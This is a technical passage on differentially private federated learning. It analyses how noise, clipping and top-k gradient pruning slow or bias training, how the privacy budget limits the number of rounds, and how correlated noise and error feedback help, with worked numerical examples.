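An update that points almost entirely in a random direction can still improve the model on average. To see why, suppose that each client sends one clipped gradient and that the server multiplies the noisy average by its own step size η. Let g be the average gradient, and assume for now that clipping has not changed it. Let ξ be the noise and ℓ the largest curvature of the loss f, meaning the fastest rate at which its slope can change. Then

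f(w − η(g + ξ)) ≤ f(w) − η g·(g + ξ) + (ℓη²/2)‖g + ξ‖²

Averaged over the noise, the expected change in the loss is at most

−η‖g‖² + (ℓη²/2)(‖g‖² + ds²)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the noise doesn't appear in it because ξ is as likely to point uphill as downhill. The second term is a penalty for curvature. Where the loss curves upward, a step in one direction raises the loss more than an equal step in the opposite direction lowers it, and the difference grows with the square of the step's length. The noise therefore adds a penalty proportional to ds².

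The gain is proportional to η and the penalty to η², so a small enough step always makes progress as long as g is not zero. The step size that maximises the guaranteed progress is

η = (1/ℓ) · ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + ds²)

Noise multiplies both the best step size and the progress per round by the square of the cosine similarity. With a cosine similarity of 0.1, both fall to about 1% of their values without noise, so the model needs roughly a hundred times as many rounds for the same progress. With a similarity of 0.995, training slows by only about 1%.

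The factor of a hundred also follows from adding up many updates. Over 100 rounds, signals that point the same way add up to 100 times the length of one, while the random noise grows only √100 = 10 times as long. So if the noise is ten times as long as the signal in each round, the accumulated noise and signal are equally long after 100 rounds.

Bu, Wang and Long (2021) proved in *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that noise has no effect on the path of training in the limit of infinitely small steps. Halving the step size doubles the number of rounds needed to cover the same distance but cuts the noise penalty in each round to a quarter, so the total penalty halves. However, every extra round uses more of the privacy budget, as the next section explains.

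The server has to shorten the step after the noise is in, because smaller local steps would shorten the updates but not the noise.

In practice, the best step size may fall much less than the formula suggests. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the language model BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. The best step size fell only gradually as they added noise, and they tested nothing smaller than a quarter of the best value without noise. One likely reason is that they used Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Those gradients include the noise, so Adam already shortens the useful part of the step as noise grows.

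### The noise floor

With a fixed step size, the loss eventually stops falling. A quadratic loss, f(w) = (c/2)‖w‖², shows where. Its best point is w = 0, its curvature is c in every direction, and its gradient is cw. One noisy round is

w ← w − η(cw + ξ) = (1 − ηc)w − ηξ

Let V be the average squared distance from the best point. The noise is independent of w, so the cross term averages to zero and each round changes V as follows:

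V ← (1 − ηc)²V + η²ds²

The gradient shrinks V by a fixed proportion in every round, while the noise adds a fixed amount. The two effects balance when V = ηds²/(c(2 − ηc)). The loss at that point, cV/2, is the noise floor:

ηds²/(2(2 − ηc))

For η = 0.1 and c = 1, the floor is about 2.6 with the cohort of 100 and about 0.00026 with the cohort of 10,000. The larger cohort's floor is 10,000 times lower because s² is inversely proportional to the square of the cohort size.

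The figure for the small cohort is too optimistic because the calculation leaves out clipping. At a loss of 2.6, the model is about 2.3 units from the best point, and the gradient there also has length 2.3. With C = 1, the clients would shorten that gradient to 1, so it would pull the model back less strongly. If all the clients have the same loss, the model instead settles at a distance of η(1 + ds²)/2 ≈ 5, where the loss is about 13. A model that started one unit away, with a loss of 0.5, would get steadily worse.

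A smaller step size lowers the floor, but training takes longer to reach it. With η = 0.001 and 100 clients, the floor is about 0.025. The part of the loss above the floor then takes about 350 rounds to halve, compared with about 3 rounds at η = 0.1.

A more general result covers any strongly convex loss, meaning one whose curvature is at least some c > 0 everywhere. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, show that for small enough step sizes the expected loss ends up no more than

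ηℓM/(2cμ)

above its minimum. Here M is the part of the update's variance that remains when the gradient shrinks to zero, and μ measures how much of the true gradient survives the defence on average. Noise alone gives μ = 1. M is the variance summed over all the parameters, which is ds², so the floor should be at most ηℓds²/(2c). In the quadratic example this comes to 5 for the small cohort, safely above the exact value of 2.6.

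However, Ren and Zhang's formula for DP-SGD omits the factor d. Theorem 3.7 gives the floor as ηℓC²z²/(2c) in the notation used here, because its proof uses the variance of a single parameter as the variance of the whole gradient. Theorem 3.9 gives the length of the same noise as about Cz√d, which implies a total variance of dC²z², and another of their proofs also uses the total variance. With the noise of the small cohort, the formula without d gives a floor of 0.000005, far below the true 2.6. The omission does not affect their general theorem, but it hides how the floor depends on model size. The proof of Theorem 3.7 also leaves out clipping bias, because it assumes that clipping does not change the average gradient.

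The bound by Chen and colleagues applies to any smooth loss, and its noise terms grow with the product of d and the step size η. Smaller steps reduce these terms but not the clipping bias.

A floor also appears in real training. *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (2026) reports the training loss of a diffusion model, which learns to generate data by removing noise from it, at noise multipliers of 0.03, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The model trained on pooled data. Each increase in the multiplier left the loss higher, and the run without clipping or noise reached the lowest loss. All four multipliers are too small to give much of a privacy guarantee.

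### Why the damage comes late

Gradients are long at the start of training and shrink as the model approaches a solution, but the noise stays the same length. The noise therefore matters most near the end. The table shows this for the cohort of 10,000, where the noise has length 0.1:

| Length of the average gradient | Cosine similarity | Best step size, relative to training without noise |
|---|---|---|
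| 1 | 0.995 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1% |

A cohort large enough to make noise almost harmless in the first rounds can therefore be far too small for the last ones. Ren and Zhang observed the same pattern in their DP-SGD runs, which at first behaved much like ordinary training. Later, the cosine similarity between the noisy and true gradients fell, and accuracy dropped below that of ordinary training.

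Ordinary SGD is noisy too, because each random batch gives a slightly different gradient, but that noise tends to fade as training converges. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) reports that on one real task the variance of this noise was proportional to the gradient's length raised to a power of about 1.1, so when the gradient fell to a tenth of its length, the variance fell to about a thirteenth. Privacy noise cannot fade like this while z and C stay fixed, because its size must not depend on the data.

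Lowering C as the gradients shrink reduces the noise and works well when the clients have similar data. With heterogeneous data, the average gradient can approach zero while the individual gradients remain large. In the earlier example with three clients, the gradients cancel at the best shared point, but C would have to be at least 6 to avoid clipping any of them. Heterogeneity therefore keeps the noise large when the average gradient is smallest.

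### Smaller steps, larger cohorts and fewer parameters

Large steps make fast progress early in training, when the gradients are still large, and small steps later lower the noise floor. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* shows that when the noise doesn't shrink with the gradient, lowering the step size at the end helps with every optimiser it analyses.

In the quadratic example, the floor disappears altogether if the server uses a step size of 1/(ct) in round t. The model's error after T rounds is then the average of T independent noise vectors, divided by c, and the expected loss is

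ds²/(2cT)

With 100 clients and c = 1, this falls to 0.01 after 5,000 rounds. The calculation ignores clipping, and its first step would leave the model about 10 units from the best point, so a real schedule has to start with smaller steps. Xu and colleagues also use steps proportional to 1/t in their theorem for strongly convex losses, to limit the effect of noise in later rounds. The error in their theorem still does not reach zero, partly because a fixed privacy budget requires more noise per round as the number of rounds grows.

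**Larger cohorts.** With central or distributed noise, doubling the cohort cuts the noise floor to a quarter, while halving the step size only halves the floor and slows training. With local noise, doubling the cohort only halves the floor. Larger cohorts require more total computation, and there may not be enough clients. In the example with a million parameters and C = z = 1, if the gradient has length 0.01, shrinking the noise to the same length would take 100,000 clients per round.

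Ponomareva and colleagues argue that, with enough data and computation, a private model can be almost as accurate as one trained without privacy. They suggest asking how much data and computation a project needs, instead of whether differential privacy will work at all.

The benefit of a larger batch seems to come mainly from the lower noise. McKenna and colleagues tested this by varying the batch size at a fixed noise per parameter. At one noise level, their smallest model reached a training loss of 3.59 with batches of 128 examples and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. They had expected larger batches to do at least as well, and could not explain the result even after ruling out the step size and a bug in the code.

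**Fewer trained parameters.** The length of the noise grows with √d and the noise floor with d. If the clients start from a pre-trained model and train only 10,000 of its million parameters, the length of the noise with 100 clients falls from 10 to 1, and the floor falls from 2.6 to 0.026. The other parameters stay fixed, so this works best when the pre-trained model already suits the task.

For models trained from scratch, the best size is also smaller with privacy than without it. McKenna and colleagues estimated that with 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 10⁸ parameters with privacy and about 10¹⁰ without it.

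Some of this cost is unavoidable. Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, studied strongly convex problems in which m clients share n records equally and protect them from the server as well as from outsiders. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable average squared error in the parameters is

d/n + md²/(n²μ²)

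In this formula μ is a privacy parameter, and smaller values mean stricter privacy. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the error added by privacy. The second term grows with d² because there are d noisy parameters and the squared length of a gradient usually grows with d too, so C² must also grow. The factor m comes from adding noise locally, and it means that splitting the same records among more clients makes the error larger.

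**Correlated noise.** The server can make the noise in later rounds partly cancel the noise from earlier ones, instead of drawing it independently each round. Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) proved in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* that this gives a lower error than independent noise, by an amount that depends partly on the problem's effective dimension. The effective dimension is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one, so nearly flat directions add little to it. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) gives an example with two parameters and an effective dimension of only 1.03, and notes that the effective dimension of large models is often far below d. With independent noise, by contrast, each parameter in the quadratic example eventually adds about ηs²/4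 to the loss, however flat its direction.

Correlated noise is easiest to use when a trusted server adds it. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, splitting correlated noise efficiently among clients over many rounds is difficult with standard secure aggregation protocols.

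## How the privacy budget limits the number of rounds

Every round of private training uses part of the privacy budget, so if the total is fixed, a longer run needs more noise in every round. This makes the previous section's remedy, taking smaller steps and training for longer, less effective.

### Adding up the cost of many rounds

In the simplest case, all N clients take part in every round and an observer sees every noisy average. Adding or removing one client shifts each clipped sum by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation zC. Taken together, the shifts over T rounds form one long list of numbers whose length is at most C√T, because squared lengths add. Detecting the client is therefore at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres lie

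μ = √T/z

standard deviations apart. This μ is the privacy parameter in the error formula by Auddy, Peng and Paul. At μ = 1, an observer who starts with even odds guesses correctly at most 69% of the time, a level that *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* describes as reasonably good protection.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy measures the same privacy loss with ρ = μ²/2. One round has ρ = 1/(2z²), where z is the noise multiplier, and ρ adds across rounds, so T rounds have ρ = T/(2z²). Keeping the total ρ at 0.5 requires z = √T, so going from 100 to 400 rounds doubles the required z from 10 to 20.

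With δ = 10⁻⁵, a total of 0.5 corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4, however many rounds the run has. For 1,000 rounds at z = 31.6, the simplest rule, which adds up the ε of each round, gives about 190. The advanced composition theorem, which accounts for random losses in different rounds partly offsetting each other, gives about 50. The noise and the protection are the same in all three calculations, so better accounting lets engineers add less noise for the same stated guarantee. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) credits tighter accounting and random sampling with making DP-SGD much more practical.

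Composition also removes the advantage that a consistent signal normally has over random noise as both accumulate over many rounds. If the noise in each round stayed the same size, 100 rounds would increase the signal a hundredfold and the noise only tenfold. But each of those rounds needs ten times as much noise as a single round that spends the whole budget, so the accumulated noise also grows a hundredfold. Extra rounds still help because clients compute new gradients at each new point and can correct the model's course.

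### Random selection of clients

Most training runs use only a small cohort in each round, and keeping its members secret reduces how much of the privacy budget each round uses. Suppose that some output of a round is three times as likely if a particular client took part as if it did not. If the client takes part with a probability of only 1%, the output is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 = 1.02 times as likely when the client belongs to the population as when it does not. The amount by which this ratio exceeds 1 has fallen from 2 to 0.02, a hundredth of its size. The privacy budget used depends roughly on the square of that amount, so it falls to about a ten-thousandth.

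The table compares three ways of running 10,000 rounds with a total privacy budget of μ = 1. The figure for secret selection comes from a standard approximation for long runs.

| Participation | z needed | Noise in the average, per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All N clients in every round | 100 | 100 C/N |
| A secret random 1% in each round | about 1.2 | about 120 C/N |
| 1% in each round, each client in 100 rounds that the observer knows | 10 | 1,000 C/N |

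When the selection of clients is secret, the average is nearly as accurate as if every client took part, and takes a hundredth of the work. If the observer knows which clients took part, the noise is about eight times larger.

Zhang and colleagues give a privacy theorem for DP-FedAvg with the same pattern. Apart from a constant and a factor for δ, it requires a noise multiplier z of (m/N)√T/ε. The server divides the noise by the cohort size m, so m cancels and the noise in the average depends on N instead. Larger cohorts therefore help much less under a fixed privacy budget than at the fixed z assumed in the previous section. The theorem holds only while ε is below a constant times (m/N)²T. When the cohort is too small to meet this condition, z grows much more slowly than m, so enlarging the cohort does reduce the noise in the average.

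Phones rarely meet the conditions for this saving. The server has to draw clients at random with a known probability, and the observer must not learn which ones were drawn. But phones typically join only while idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so the server can draw only from those available at that moment. If 20,000 phones out of a million are available and the server picks 10,000, each available phone has a 50% chance of taking part instead of 1%, and loses most of the saving. Charging also follows habits, so someone who knows that a person charges their phone at eleven every night can guess which rounds it joined. The server always knows which clients it selected, so random selection does not help hide a client's data from it.

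A cap on the number of rounds each phone joins and a minimum gap between those rounds are much easier to enforce, and neither depends on chance or secrecy. With independent noise, however, they leave the server with the unfavorable case in the last row of the table.

### The best number of rounds

Zhang and colleagues combined the required noise with their convergence bound, under the assumption that C is large enough to clip nothing. The result limits the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the run. Let s be the total step, the product of the server's step size, the clients' step size, the number of local steps and T. Apart from terms that ordinary federated averaging also has, and leaving out constants, the bound is

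1/s + s·k, with k = d·ln(1/δ)/(Nε)²

The term 1/s falls as training moves the model further from its starting point. The term s·k is the effect of the noise, which rises with s. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 1/√k, where both terms equal √k and the bound is

2√(d·ln(1/δ))/(Nε)

Ignoring the logarithm, this is of order √d/(Nε). The table uses d = 1,000,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and its last column assumes that each round adds 0.1 to s.

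| Clients N | ε | Smallest bound | Best total step s | Best number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.07 | 29 | 290 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.007 | 290 | 2,900 |

The best number of rounds is lower when the privacy budget is stricter or the population is smaller. Training for twice the best number of rounds raises the bound by 25%, and training for ten times as many raises it fivefold. Without privacy, the noise term disappears and the 1/s term keeps shrinking with longer training.

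Smaller steps do not get around this limit. If the server halves the step size and doubles the number of rounds, s stays the same and so does the noise term. A given amount of noise has less effect at each step, but the longer run needs twice the noise variance, and the two effects cancel. Smaller steps reduce only the ordinary terms of federated averaging.

N is the number of clients because the guarantee covers all the data a client holds. The rate for DP-SGD has the same form, but there N is the number of training examples. If each client held 100 examples, training on the pooled data with a sample-level guarantee at the same ε would give a bound 100 times lower.

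The formula is better at showing how the error scales than at predicting accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet, with 3.3 million parameters, on 1,920 clients at ε = 1.5. The formula gives 4.3 here, about sixty times the value in the first row of the table, yet the noise lowered accuracy on EMNIST by only 0.16 points. For ResNet-18, with 11.1 million parameters and a looser ε of 5, the formula gives only 2.4, but the noise lowered accuracy by 3.76 points. The constants that the formula omits, including how sharply each network's loss curves, evidently have a large effect.

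Engineers also have to choose the number of rounds before training starts, because the noise in the first round depends on it. Training for more rounds than planned exceeds the budget, while stopping early means every round had more noise than the budget required.

In simulations of logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, Auddy and colleagues found that the error in the parameters first fell and then rose as they allowed more iterations. At μ = 2 the error climbed steeply beyond about 100 iterations, while at the looser privacy setting of μ = 6 it stayed much closer to the error without privacy.

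For strongly convex losses, the best number of rounds is small. The initial error shrinks by a fixed factor in each round, while the error from noise grows in proportion to the planned number of rounds. For example, if the squared error starts at 1 and halves every round, and noise adds 0.001 for each planned round, the total is lowest with nine rounds (about 0.011) and rises to 0.1 with 100.

### Noise that cancels earlier noise

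The model after t rounds depends on the sum of all the updates so far. If the noise in each round is independent, the error in that sum grows as √t. Correlated noise slows this growth by cancelling part of the noise added in earlier rounds.

Cancelling all the earlier noise gains nothing. Suppose that each client takes part in one of 1,000 rounds, that the target is μ = 1, and that ξₜ is the fresh noise in round t. If the server adds ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁, the running sum contains only ξₜ. But the observer then sees every running sum under a single layer of noise, and a client who took part in round 1 has shifted all 1,000 of them. The shifts have a combined length of C√1000, so the fresh noise has to be 31.6 times as large. Partial cancellation works much better:

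| Noise in round t | Standard deviation of ξₜ | Noise in the running sum after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ξₜ | C | 31.6 C |
| ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁ | 31.6 C | 31.6 C |
| ξₜ − ½ξₜ₋₁ − ⅛ξₜ₋₂ − (1/16)ξₜ₋₃ − … | 1.8 C | 3.3 C |

Partial cancellation cuts the noise in the final sum to about a tenth. Over 10,000 rounds, the noise would rise only to 4.0 C, compared with 100 C for independent noise. It still grows with the number of rounds, T, but it follows the logarithm of T instead of its square root.

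Matrix factorisation is a systematic way to find such patterns. Let A be the T × T matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying A by the list of updates gives all the running sums. The server splits A into a product LR, adds noise to R times the updates, and multiplies the result by L. For clients who take part once, the longest column of R determines how much noise the guarantee requires, and the rows of L determine how much of that noise reaches each running sum. With independent noise, R is the identity matrix, and with complete cancellation, L is. In the best row of the table, L and R are both the square root of A, which keeps the columns of R and the rows of L fairly short. Each of the other two choices makes one of these very long.

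*Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (2025) traces the method to older tree mechanisms. In a tree mechanism for 1,024 rounds, the server adds noise to the sums of blocks of 1, 2, 4, ..., 1,024 rounds. It can then build any running sum from at most ten blocks. Each round belongs to eleven blocks, so z must be √11, and the noise in a running sum is at most √10 × √11 C ≈ 10.5 C, compared with 32 C for independent noise. Researchers adapted this idea to training in 2021 under the name DP-FTRL, for "follow the regularized leader", and recast it as matrix factorisation in 2022. They have since looked for more efficient factorisations and ways to handle clients who take part repeatedly.

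Each time a client takes part, it adds to the total shift, so repeated participation increases the privacy loss. The guarantee therefore depends on how often a client may take part and how far apart its rounds must be. A phone system can enforce these limits, so correlated noise suits phones better than random selection does. Google has used correlated noise for keyboard models. The server also has to reproduce the earlier noise, which amounts to a billion numbers for a million parameters and 1,000 rounds. Some designs save memory by stopping the cancellation after a set number of rounds or by summarising the earlier noise in a few running totals.

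### When the observer sees only the final model

The accounting so far assumes that the observer sees every intermediate model. If the observer sees only the final model, noise from later rounds can help hide a client's earlier contributions.

With the quadratic loss from the previous section, each round multiplies the distance from the best point by 1 − ηc, so the shift that a client caused in round 1 fades while the server keeps adding noise. If ηc = 0.1 and clipping has no effect, the total μ for the final model never exceeds √19/z, the value that composition gives for 19 rounds, even after 10,000 rounds of training. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) proves that privacy loss levels off in this way for random batches and losses that are strongly convex and smooth (the slope cannot change arbitrarily fast). Related work extended the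 result to losses that are merely convex, but neural networks do not have convex losses.

Without convexity, nearby models can move apart during training, so an earlier difference between them need not fade. Confining the parameters to a region of diameter D limits how far apart the models can get. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) proves that privacy loss then levels off for smooth non-convex loss functions as well, at a level that grows with D², compared with D in the convex case. Chen and colleagues extended this result to wireless federated learning, again for an observer who sees only the final model. In their bound, selecting fewer clients or using smaller batches lowers the privacy loss further. They consider the limit on D mild, although their own calculations use a diameter of only 0.5.

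Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* that people rarely confine the parameters when training models in practice, and their analysis drops that requirement. It covers federated averaging with several local steps, where clients clip their gradients and add noise of constant size to their uploads. Local losses must be smooth but may be non-convex. The guarantee protects a single training record, not a whole client, against an observer who sees only the final global model.

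If step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/t, μ provably never exceeds √2 ≈ 1.41 times its value after the first round. Ordinary composition gives a lower limit, even if the observer sees every model. A record's influence on the update in round t is at most 1/t of what it was in the first round, while the noise stays the same size. Each round's contribution to μ² therefore falls at least as fast as 1/t², so the contributions sum to less than 1.65 times the first, and μ stays below √1.65 ≈ 1.28 times its first-round value. But relative to the update, the noise is 1,000 times as large in round 1,000 as in round 1, and the steps of a million rounds add up to only about 14 times the first step.

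Sun and colleagues also claim that privacy loss levels off with a constant step size, and for FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises clients for moving far from the model they received. This cannot hold for every smooth loss, because linear losses are smooth and their privacy loss keeps growing. The gradient of a linear loss is the same everywhere, so one record pushes the model in the same direction in every round. After T rounds, the push has grown T-fold but the noise only √T-fold, so μ grows as √T without limit. Annamalai cites the same calculation for DP-SGD. The FedProx penalty does not change it, because each round starts again from the current model.

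Annamalai also shows that hiding the intermediate models does not always reduce the privacy loss. He designed a non-convex loss function whose gradient keeps a running total in the model's parameters, adding new evidence at each step about whether a certain record is in the data. The final model then leaks exactly as much as all the intermediate ones together, and simulated attacks reached the theoretical limit. Nobody would train on this loss function, but it shows that any privacy gain from hiding the intermediate models must depend on properties of the loss function. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) finds that, for non-convex loss functions in general, hiding the intermediate models gives no privacy gain when batches are large relative to the noise. With small batches it may help, though the privacy loss settles at a constant above zero.

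The lower bound on privacy loss requires keeping intermediate models hidden, which is hard in ordinary federated learning because the server sends the current model to clients in every round. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues compared two successive models. The lower bound could apply to outsiders who receive only the finished model, or to a system that keeps all training inside trusted hardware. Against other participants, the full privacy loss from composition still applies.

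### Limits that no algorithm can beat

The error formula by Auddy and colleagues in the previous section described clients with equal numbers of records. Their general result, in the same setting, allows clients of different sizes and sets a limit for every procedure that uses a fresh batch of data in each round. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a client with nᵢ records contributes no more information than

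min(nᵢ, nᵢ²μ²/d)

records would without privacy. With d = 100 and μ = 0.5, a client with 400 records counts in full, a client with 100 records counts as 25, and a client with 10 records counts as a quarter of a record. Ten thousand clients with 10 records each hold 100,000 records between them but are worth only 2,500.

Several methods come close to this limit, and they differ mainly in the number of rounds. Clients that send a noisy gradient every round need a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the total number of records. Starting from an average of locally trained models reduces this to the logarithm of the number of clients. FedNewton, which Auddy and colleagues propose, needs only two. Clients first train on half of their data, and the server averages the results. Each client then estimates the curvature of the loss around that average, computes a gradient from the other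 half of its data, and uses both to move directly to the estimated minimum. It adds noise to the result once, so the dominant privacy error no longer grows with the number of training steps.

FedNewton reaches the limit only if the number of clients is well below the number of records raised to the power ⅔. For a million records, that means well below 10,000 clients. When Auddy and colleagues divided 20,000 simulated records among more and more clients, the error of federated averaging rose sharply, while the errors of FedNewton and the two gradient-based methods stayed fairly stable. None of these guarantees covers neural networks, because their losses are not convex. For neural networks, Auddy and colleagues applied the Newton step only to the last layer, because applying it to all the parameters could make training unstable.

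## How gradient pruning distorts the shared model

Gradient pruning harms training by dropping whichever entries of an update are currently small. On a single machine, this mostly slows training, but when many clients each prune their own updates, the average can point away from the solution. Pruning adds no noise and uses no privacy budget, so it doesn't limit the number of rounds.

### What top-k pruning keeps

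Gradient pruning is also called top-k pruning, because the client keeps only the k = (1 − p)d largest entries. With d = 5 and p = 0.6, the update (0.1, −3, 0.5, 2, −0.2) becomes (0, −3, 0, 2, 0). The squared length of the part it removes is at most

‖x − top-k(x)‖² ≤ (1 − k/d)‖x‖² = p‖x‖²

This contraction bound holds because pruning removes the entries with the smallest magnitudes, so their average square cannot exceed the average square of all the entries. Sahu, Dutta and colleagues (2021) show in *Rethinking gradient sparsification as total error minimization* that keeping any other k entries cannot give a smaller error.

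The bound is tight only when all entries have the same magnitude. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 10% hold about 44% of the squared length and the largest 1% hold about 8.5%. *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning* (Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues, 2020) estimated from the gradients of simple regression models that the five largest entries held three to five times as much of the squared length as five random ones.

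For a single gradient g, the earlier inequality for noisy steps also bounds how much pruning slows training. With a step size of 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the largest curvature, the loss falls by at least ‖top-k(g)‖²/(2ℓ), compared with ‖g‖²/(2ℓ) without pruning. The guaranteed decrease is therefore multiplied by the fraction of the squared length that pruning keeps. At p = 0.9, training takes ten times as many rounds in the worst case, and about 2.3 times as many if the gradient's entries stay normally distributed.

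That share is also the squared cosine similarity between the pruned and the original gradient, the same factor by which noise slows training. Unlike noise, pruning a single gradient does not force the server to take smaller steps. It also leaves no noise floor, because the pruning error shrinks along with the gradient.

### Why the error does not average out

Pruning errors can all point in the same direction and add up over many rounds, whereas noise partly cancels. For example, if a client computes the gradient (10, 1) in every round and keeps only the largest entry, it sends (10, 0) each time. After 100 rounds, the second parameter has missed 100 updates from that client.

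On a single machine, this corrects itself. As the first parameter approaches its best value, its gradient falls below that of the second, and the client starts sending the second entry instead.

With many clients the correction can fail, because a client's gradient may not shrink as the shared model improves. Suppose three clients have the gradients (3, 1), (−1, −2) and (−2, 1) at the best shared point. These add up to zero, so ordinary training stays there. If each client sends only its largest entry, the pruned gradients are (3, 0), (0, −2) and (−2, 0), which add up to (1, −2), and the model moves away. Clipping causes a similar bias, but it does so by shrinking whole updates by different factors instead of deleting different entries from each.

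Li and Li (2022), in *Analysis of Error Feedback in Federated Non-Convex Optimization with Biased Compression*, proved a bound for clients that send pruned or similarly compressed updates directly. The bound contains an error term that remains no matter how many rounds the clients train.

A client can avoid the bias by pruning at random. *Collaborative Learning over Wireless Networks* (Ozfatura, Gündüz and Poor, 2021) describes one scheme in which the client keeps each entry with a certain probability and divides the kept entries by that probability, so the result is correct on average. But the random error can be large. If the probability is 10% for every entry, the expected squared length of the pruned update is ten times that of the original.

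### Three clients that push the model the wrong way

Beznosikov and colleagues constructed a case in which pruning makes the model diverge. It has three parameters and three clients. Each client's loss is ⟨a, x⟩² + ¼‖x‖², where x is the vector of parameters, a is a vector that differs between clients, and ⟨a, x⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The model starts at (t, t, t), with t > 0, and each client keeps one entry of its gradient.

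| Client | Vector a | Gradient at (t, t, t) | Gradient after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, 2, 2) | (−5.5t, 4.5t, 4.5t) | (−5.5t, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −3, 2) | (4.5t, −5.5t, 4.5t) | (0, −5.5t, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 2, −3) | (4.5t, 4.5t, −5.5t) | (0, 0, −5.5t) |
| Average | | (1.17t, 1.17t, 1.17t) | (−1.83t, −1.83t, −1.83t) |

For each parameter, two clients have a gradient of 4.5t and one has a gradient of −5.5t. These sum to 3.5t, so without pruning every parameter would move down. Pruning deletes both 4.5t entries and keeps the −5.5t entry, so every parameter moves up.

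The three parameters stay equal to one another, so every round multiplies them by the same factor, which is 1 + 11η/6 with pruning and 1 − 7η/6 without it. At a step size of η = 0.1, these factors are 1.18 and 0.88. After ten rounds, the parameters have grown to 5.4 times their starting value with pruning and shrunk to 0.29 times without it. The average loss, 1.75t², has risen 29-fold with pruning and fallen to about 8% of its starting value without it.

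A smaller step size only slows the divergence, since 1 + 11η/6 exceeds 1 for every positive η. All three clients' losses are lowest at x = 0, so conflicting minima don't cause the divergence. Each client's pruned gradient keeps 43% of the original's squared length and lies within 50 degrees of it, and the damage appears only when the pruned gradients are averaged.

The construction extends to more parameters and to any k below d/2, so it covers pruning ratios above one half. It needs one client for every possible choice of k entries, or 210 clients for d = 10 and k = 4. Real clients are very unlikely to match this arrangement, but the example still rules out a general guarantee for top-k pruning on its own. *Communication-Efficient Gluon in Federated Learning* (Qian, Gaponov et al., 2026) cites it as the reason to add error feedback.

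### A theorem that covers only one gradient

Ren and Zhang prove that pruning leaves no gap between the final loss and the lowest possible loss. Their general bound on this gap is ηℓM/(2cμ), and the leftover variance M is zero because top-k pruning involves no randomness. They compare the extreme case of keeping a single gradient entry to coordinate descent, which adjusts one parameter at a time and converges on convex losses.

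The bound also requires μ to be positive, which means that the defended gradient must point at least partly in the same direction as the true one. For one pruned gradient this always holds, with μ at least 1 − p. (The published proof has p in place of 1 − p, which would imply that heavier pruning preserves the direction better. The conclusion survives the correction for any p below 1.)

In federated learning, however, each client prunes its own gradient before the server averages them. In the three-client example, the average of the pruned gradients points opposite to the true gradient, so no positive μ exists and the theorem does not apply. The convergence result also assumes a strongly convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks. In Ren and Zhang's test, with three clients and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pruning at p = 0.9 lowered accuracy from 91.21% to 89.66%.

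### Error feedback

Error feedback works for pruning as well as for clipping. Client i keeps a residual eᵢ, which starts at zero. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes its update Δᵢ and adds the residual, which gives vᵢ = eᵢ + Δᵢ.
2. It sends top-k(vᵢ) to the server.
3. It stores the remainder, vᵢ − top-k(vᵢ), as the new residual.

An entry too small to send keeps accumulating until it is among the k largest. The table follows client 1 from the divergence example, in units of ηt. Its values hold when the step size is so small that the gradients barely change and the clients break ties so that each sends a different parameter.

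| Round | Residual plus new update | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5.5, −4.5, −4.5) | 5.5 for parameter 1 |
| 2 | (5.5, −9, −9) | −9 for parameter 2 |
| 3 | (11, −4.5, −13.5) | −13.5 for parameter 3 |
| 4 | (16.5, −9, −4.5) | 16.5 for parameter 1 |
| 5 | (5.5, −13.5, −9) | −13.5 for parameter 2 |
| 6 | (11, −4.5, −13.5) | −13.5 for parameter 3 |

Round 7 looks like round 4, and the cycle repeats. The other two clients do the same with the parameters in a different order, so every parameter receives 16.5, −13.5 and −13.5 over three rounds, a total of −10.5. Without pruning, it would receive 5.5 − 4.5 − 4.5 = −3.5 per round, which is also −10.5 over three rounds. The model moves the wrong way in the first round and every third round after that, but overall it approaches the solution as fast as it would without pruning.

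More generally, as Gorbunov, Kovalev and colleagues (2020) set out in *Linearly Converging Error Compensated SGD*, everything a client has sent equals the sum of its updates minus its current residual. If no update is longer than u, the contraction bound keeps the residual no longer than u·√p/(1 − √p), so the missing part matters less and less as training goes on. In the worst case, a client holds back the equivalent of about 18 full rounds of work at p = 0.9 and about 200 at p = 0.99.

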